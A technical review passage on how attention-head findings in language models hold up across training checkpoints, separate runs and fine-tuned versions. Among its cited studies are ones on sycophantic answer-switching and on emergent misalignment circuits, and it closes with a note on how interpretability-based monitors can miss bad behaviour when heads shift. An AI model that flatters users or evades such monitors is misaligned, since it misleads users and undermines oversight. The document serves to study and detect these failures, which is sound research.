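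To test whether the heads copy names, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the values that the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name with values from a prompt that had another name there. In the official 160M model, this lowered the original name's logit by 2.03 and raised the other name's by 2.26.

Head 4.6 is one of the 21 heads in the official model. Tigges and colleagues found that it became a Name Mover at about 4 billion tokens, roughly when accuracy is lowest. This is compatible with the low accuracy because their test measures only whether a head would raise the logit of a name it attends to, so a head can pass while copying the wrong name.

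Replacing the same heads later in training helped much less, and not in every model. In a related test on the official 160M model, the set of heads eventually began to support the right answer. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that a head's importance depends on the computation around it, so its role at one checkpoint may not hold throughout training.

The results support the conclusion about checkpoints, but it is less clear that the surrounding computation caused the change, because training was also changing the copying heads' own matrices. Putting the early versions of these heads into the finished model would help separate the two causes.

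Such reversals do not always occur. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. This had a small positive effect on the model's preference for the right verb both early in training (0.020) and at the end (0.022).

### A trained head in a less trained network

To test what the early models lacked, Dahiya and Blondin also found the head in each finished model whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name. In Pythia-160M this is head 8.9, which gives 93% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and strongly lowers that name's logit. At training step 2,000, the same head gave the second mention less than 1% of its attention and had almost no direct effect on that name's logit.

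They then copied the finished head's matrices into the early model and changed nothing else. This almost directly tests whether a head can perform its function in a different network.

| Pythia model | Logit difference in the early model | With the finished head | Share of the gap to the finished model closed | Share closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
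| 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

In every model, one head was enough to reverse the average preference, even though the rest of the network was only about 1% through training. The early head differed from the finished one in more than strength. In the 160M model, multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 36.3%.

The finished head still depends on its inputs. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first feed-forward layer in the fully trained 160M model with its output on a prompt without a repeated name, the head's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68. So the early network must already have supplied at least some of the information the transplanted head needed. A head can work in a network very different from its own if that network provides suitable inputs, much as Granite's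 softmax layers could use queries built by a block from Qwen.

### Separately trained models

Models with the same architecture but different random starting weights often develop the same abilities in different places. Rivière and Trott examined nine further runs of Pythia-14M. In all of them, attention to the word that settles the meaning changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and layer 4 in the rest. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a wider spread in six runs of a small model on a retrieval task. Each run relied on a different small set of heads, in layer 0 in one run and in layers 6 and 7 in another. Ablating these heads almost destroyed task performance, while ablating matched random heads had almost no effect.

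When a function appears in training may be more predictable than where it appears. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares heads that attend to the preceding token across several training runs of four Pythia model sizes. In larger models, these heads appeared earlier, and their attention to the preceding token rose faster and peaked higher.

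Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured the stability of heads more systematically. They trained 26 kinds of small transformer, with 2 to 12 layers, 50 times each (5 times for the largest). Since head numbers are arbitrary, they compared each head with all the heads in the same layer of another run and kept the best match. For a head $h$ in run $m$, with $N$ runs and a set $P$ of 100 prompts, the stability score is

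$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \ne m}\ \max_{h'} \left[ \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_h(p),\, A_{h'}(p)\big) \right]$$

Here $A_h(p)$ is the head's table of attention weights on prompt $p$, and $h'$ ranges over the heads in the same layer of run $n$.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, the average score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, scores rose only slightly, and the best match for a middle-layer head was often in a neighboring layer. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights small, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and hardly affected prediction error.

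They also ablated each head in one run of each model. In deeper layers, unstable heads tended to matter more than the other heads in their layer, but the correlations were small and noisy. With eight heads in a layer, even unrelated measurements typically have a correlation of almost 0.4, positive or negative. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for interpretability, because the heads that most need explaining would be the hardest to find again in another model.

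### How matching can mislead

A high score shows only that another run has a head with a similar attention pattern. Matching by attention could, for example, pair a Name Mover with one of the heads that counteract it.

The score can also be high because all the heads in a layer look alike. Bali and colleagues found that heads within a single model resemble one another most in the early and late layers, where stability is also highest. If every candidate is a good match, finding one is weak evidence that a particular role has reappeared. We could account for this by comparing a head's similarity to its best match in another run with its similarity to other heads in its own run.

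Flatter attention raises the score too. Suppose one head gives three tokens attention scores of 2, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0, 2 and 0. After softmax, the cosine similarity of their weights is 0.28. If both heads' queries shrink by half, the similarity rises to 0.69, although the heads still give the most weight to different tokens. Some of the improvement from weight decay could therefore come from flatter attention rather than more consistent roles. This would fit Bali and colleagues' finding that layers with larger query weights were less stable in all 18 kinds of model with at least four layers.

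Prompt length has a similar effect. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads have identical attention at that position. A head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the preceding token have a similarity of 0.2 on a five-token prompt but 0.02 on a fifty-token one. This may explain part of the sharp fall in stability that Bali and colleagues saw with longer prompts.

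Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads that write to it. This is plausible, since the outputs of different heads can add up to the same result. But they measured the stream with centered kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and the heads with cosine similarity, so the scores are not directly comparable. Applying centered kernel alignment to the heads' outputs as well would be a fairer test.

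### Head numbers and descriptions

Within one training run, a head's number refers to the same matrices, even as training changes their values. A head's earlier label is therefore a reasonable first guess about its function at a later checkpoint, especially after pretraining, when most retrieval heads keep their roles. Head 4.6 shows that the label still needs to be checked.

A head's number can't be used to match heads between separately trained models. In two GPT-2 models trained by a group at Stanford, Dahiya and Blondin found that the main suppressing head was 10.10 in one and 10.7 in the other. OpenAI's GPT-2 small also has a well-known suppression head numbered 10.7. The match in the second number is a coincidence, though the layers may match because similar heads often develop at similar depths. Numbering also varies between papers, since Tigges and colleagues count from zero and Rivière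 and Trott count from one.

The alternative is to describe the function and search every head for it, as Tigges and colleagues did at each checkpoint. The description needs to cover what the head attends to, what it writes and how it affects the answer. A head that copies the wrong name would pass a test of copying alone, and a test on "marinated lamb" alone would not distinguish head 3.1 from head 3.2.

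Some descriptions of attention heads work well. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues found 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head, and all 25 belonged to the core shared by circuits extracted from different inputs.

A search will always rank some head first, even if no head performs the function. The researcher needs a minimum score, a comparison with random heads, and an estimate of how much of the total effect comes from the selected heads. If no head passes but the model still performs the task, the function may be spread over many heads. Rivière and Trott may have found such a case in Pythia-410M, where disabling the six most promising heads had no clear effect on the layer that best distinguished word meanings.

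## What does this mean for interpreting and editing a modified model?

Researchers usually study the heads of one version of a model, but others may want to apply the findings to a later one. For example, a developer may fine-tune a model after someone has published a list of its important heads, or a safety team may want to monitor the same heads in the next release. If one version was trained from the other, or both from the same base model, their head numbers still correspond, so researchers can start with the old list and test it on the new version.

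### Using an old list on a new version

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran this kind of test on a form of sycophancy. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B", and looked for heads that made a model switch from the right answer to the suggested one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two other models, they took the eight most influential heads and reset their outputs at the last token to the values they had without the cue. This undid 69% to 92% of the switches, compared with at most 8% for random heads.

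They then fine-tuned Llama's base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations and tested the eight heads identified in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Resetting those heads undid 54% to 73% of the new models' switches, compared with at most 3% for random heads. In models fine-tuned on 200 coding examples instead, resetting the eight heads undid 37% to 58%. The heads were still useful for explaining switches in these models, but they accounted for a smaller share than in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

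The list also doesn't show what training changed. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin replaced the important heads' query and output matrices in fine-tuned models with those from the base model, the models followed cues about as often as before. The heads carried the cue's influence, but changes to those matrices did not explain how the fine-tuned models differed from their base models.

### Moving head outputs between versions

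A more direct test is to run two versions of a model on the same text and insert a head's output from one into the other. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used this test in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples also behaves badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

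To find the heads involved, they took 50 prompts, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer, and calculated the average difference between the two answers in the residual stream. They then inserted each fine-tuned head's output into the original model and measured how far this moved the stream in the misaligned direction at layer 23. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22, which have 96 heads in total. Three random lists of five heads from those layers would have 0.01 heads in common on average.

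Next, they replaced the top five heads' outputs in each fine-tuned model with the original model's outputs while the model wrote its answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the top five. Each condition produced 144 answers, 16 to each of nine prompts. The table shows the percentage that another language model judged misaligned but coherent.

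| Fine-tuning data | No heads replaced | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

In each model, replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of the ten random sets, without making the answers less coherent. The evidence is weakest for the medical model, where replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment by 10.6 percentage points more than replacing a random set did on average, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. The test also used only nine prompts, and having 16 answers to each helps less than having more prompts would, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

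Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models. Let $S$ be the average log-probability per token of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of an acceptable one. They calculated how much of the heads' effect a donor model could supply:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{donor's heads}} - S_{\text{original model's heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}} - S_{\text{original model's heads}}}$$

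In the financial model, the average $S$ was 0.013 with its own heads' outputs, −0.107 with the original model's and −0.037 with the medical model's. The medical model's outputs therefore recovered a little over half of the difference between the first two values. Average recovery ranged from 0.59 to 1.19 across the six pairings, so the three heads' effects are partly interchangeable between models. But recovery on single prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73, the experiment didn't include swaps of random heads for comparison, and the fixed answers all came from the medical model. The experiment also covers only one base model and one training run for each kind of data.

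It also doesn't show that fine-tuning changed these heads. The inserted outputs come from heads that read the original model's residual stream, so inserting them also undoes the effects of any changes in earlier layers. As *Weight Patching* (2026) points out, inserting activations from one model into another shows where a difference takes effect, but finding which weights caused it requires copying weights between the models.

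### Seventeen heads or one direction

An informal experiment posted online in August 2026 compared copying head outputs between models with a simpler repair, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. A greedy search over all 784 heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward layers chose 17 heads. The experimenter inserted those heads' outputs from the clean model into the fine-tuned one, then had a language model grade answers to 36 new questions without labels showing which version wrote them.

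The bad model gave 3 safe answers and the clean model gave 30. Inserting the 17 heads' outputs raised the bad model's count to 27. Removing a single direction, the average difference between the two models' residual streams, raised it only to 10. Adding that direction to the clean model did not reliably make it bad. On 15 questions, it lowered the number of safe answers from 14 to 9, but a random direction of the same size also lowered the number to 12.

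The gap between 27 and 10 is too large to be chance, but the comparison favors the heads. Their outputs come from running the clean model on the same question, so they can contain information about its answer, while a fixed direction contains nothing about the particular question. A random set of 17 components did much less than the chosen heads on a multiple-choice test, but the test of written answers did not include a random set. The parts of the model that fine-tuning had changed most were not the parts with the largest effect on behavior. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with the same fault, a similar repair raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, but only after the experimenter adjusted the search. Each model had a single training run.

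### Does locating a fact tell you where to edit it?

To edit one fact in a model, such as the city where a building stands, engineers have often located the layer that seems to store the fact and changed the weights there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether choosing the layer this way helps. Their experiments concern feed-forward layers rather than attention heads, but the reasoning applies to both.

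Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, adds noise to the words that name the subject, restores the normal output of a few neighboring layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. In a test on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the success of ROME, an editing method. Adding the tracing results for the same layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with a stronger tracing result were slightly harder to change.

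ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2%. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model adds in another. Causal tracing identifies the layers that carry a fact in the current model, which are not necessarily the layers where an edit would work best. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters.

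Later work mostly supports them, with some exceptions:

- Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested heads directly. An earlier method had made Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding fixed vectors to 16 of its 1,024 heads, and the same method did much worse on random heads. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning every layer's output matrix. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough on their own.
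- Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is often no better a guide than updating the whole model. But they had more success when they edited only the feed-forward layers that look up a fact, and left alone the components that turn it into an answer. The old fact was then less likely to return when they asked a multiple-choice question, or when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested the other half.
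- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that tracing and editing success varied almost identically across layers in one model ($\rho = 0.98$) but not in another ($\rho = 0.33$).
- Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, report that the assumption also fails in controlled tests of unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model.

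These results could mean that location doesn't matter, or that current methods don't find it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by training a model on personal details of invented people while restricting that training to randomly chosen weights. They then tried to remove the details. The best existing method made the model stop revealing email addresses, but it hardly targeted the right weights. A weight that stored the information had only a 51.5% chance of showing more sign of the removal than one that didn't. When they gave a simple method the correct locations, this chance rose to 91.5%, and fewer of the addresses came back after further training. For numerical details such as phone numbers, removal by either method withstood further training equally well. Accurate locations can therefore help, although random single weights may be quite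 unlike the places where models normally store facts.

### When the edit is more training

If the edit is fine-tuning, the important components may also change during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) located 800 weight matrices that mattered for a task in Mistral-7B, about a fifth of the total, and fine-tuned only those. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 randomly chosen matrices with the same mix of attention and feed-forward parts.

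They argue that locating components in advance works for factual knowledge, which depends mostly on feed-forward layers, but fails for skills that depend on attention, because attention circuits move more during training. In one test, the model had to unlearn either biology facts or the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Using the located matrices instead of random ones raised the forgetting score from 0.716 to 0.736 for biology, and only from 0.952 to 0.955 for the sequences. The gain of 0.02 for biology is weak support for the distinction. The attention circuits also varied more between samples of data at a single checkpoint, so some of their apparent movement may be noise.

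The most useful result came from fine-tuning the whole model, locating the important matrices in the result, and then starting again with only those matrices trainable. This clearly improved accuracy on arithmetic. Locating the matrices after a trial run can therefore work better than locating them in the original model, though it requires training twice.

### A procedure for checking old findings

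Anyone who wants to rely on an old finding about heads could check it in seven steps.

1. Before modifying the model, write down the head's supposed function, the prompts that will test it and the result that would count against it. Otherwise it is easy to choose a test afterwards that the head passes. Wording matters too. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the phrasing. The prompts should also suit both versions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that most base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, which made fine-tuning appear to cause more cue-following than it did.
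2. Score several samples of prompts in the intact model, to see how much the ranking varies without any modification.
3. In the modified model, measure separately what the heads attend to, what they write and how the answer depends on them. A head can keep its attention pattern and lose its effect. If the claim is that a head carries a particular instruction or operation, ablation is not enough. Quirke requires that moving the head's output to another prompt change which answer comes first, and not merely raise a probability.
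4. Ablate heads in sets as well as singly, because a head with a backup can look useless on its own.
5. Compare each set with random heads from the same layers, since removing any heads may do some damage and some layers are more sensitive than others. If the chosen set does more damage than all of 19 random sets, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20. With 99 random sets it is 1 in 100. The random sets should leave out heads already known to matter. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin swapped attention patterns between two versions of Tulu-3-8B, some random sets of layers had almost as much effect as the chosen layers. Those sets all contained a layer with an important head, and the effect was much smaller in 20 new sets that excluded such layers.
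6. Score every head in the modified model, including those that ranked low before. Testing only the old list can show that its members still matter, but can't reveal new ones.
7. If the modification is large, make it in stages and score the heads again between them. A head that was safe to remove at the start may have become necessary by the third stage.

### Twenty heads, fourteen survivors

In a hypothetical example, a researcher ranks a model's 1,024 heads by how much they attend to the relevant passage in a retrieval test. An engineer then prunes 224 heads, none of them in the top 20, and fine-tunes the model. On a new sample of prompts, 14 of the original top 20 are still in the top 20.

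The lists from before and after the modification share 14 of their 20 heads. Two random lists of 20 from the remaining 800 heads would share 0.5 heads on average, so most of the list has clearly survived. In the intact model, a new sample of prompts alone replaced two to four heads. Six dropped out after the modification, so it probably changed something too. Four of the six now rank between 21 and 35, just below the cutoff, and the other two rank below 300.

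The researcher next checks the outputs of the 14 surviving heads. Twelve raise the right answer's logit about as much as before. The other two still attend to the same passage, but their direct effect on that logit has fallen by two thirds, so counting all 14 as unchanged would be wrong.

Finally, the researcher ablates several sets of heads in the modified model.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy (%) |
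|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| 14 survivors | 58 |
| 6 that dropped out | 88 |
| 6 newcomers to the top 20 | 81 |
| Old top 20 (survivors and dropouts) | 41 |
| New top 20 (survivors and newcomers) | 15 |
| All 26 | 6 |

In 99 tries, ablating 14 random heads from the same layers never lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, so the survivors still matter for this task. The six dropouts also still contribute, even the ones that now rank much lower. Ablating them alone lowers accuracy by only 2 points, but once the survivors are ablated, ablating the dropouts as well lowers it by another 17 points, compared with at most 8 for six random heads.

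The newcomers matter even more. Ablating them alone lowers performance by 9 points, but ablating them after the survivors lowers it by 43. An engineer who protected only the old top 20 in the next round of pruning could delete six heads that the model now depends on heavily.

These results don't show that the heads that newly appeared took over a function from the heads that dropped out. The former may already have been backups in the original model, and ablating the same sets of heads there would help settle this. The results also don't show whether the two heads that remained but weakened changed because of their own matrices or their input, or whether any of this holds for tasks other than this retrieval test.

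### What checking costs

Scoring heads by attention takes little compute, because one run over the prompts scores them all. In the invented case, most of the evaluations are for random sets. The six ablations in the table take one evaluation each. The three comparisons, for the survivors, the dropouts alone and the dropouts after the survivors, use 99 random sets each and take another 297. Using 19 random sets per comparison reduces the total from 303 to 63. Ablating each of the 800 remaining heads once would take 800 evaluations, and re-scoring after every removal can take hundreds of times as many evaluations as ranking once.

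A static ranking is often good enough when a few heads stand out clearly, the modification is small, and the engineer will test the finished model anyway. It can also work for a large modification if training follows. HydraHead and Retrieval-Aware Distillation both used scores from the original model to choose which softmax heads to keep, then trained hybrids that retrieved well. Testing the finished model will probably reveal a poor choice of heads.

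An outdated list of heads is riskier when people use it to explain a model or monitor it for bad behavior. If the behavior now depends on other heads, a monitor that reads the old ones may miss it, even though the model performs just as well on ordinary tests. For these uses, it makes sense to repeat at least the whole-model search and the set ablations for every new version.
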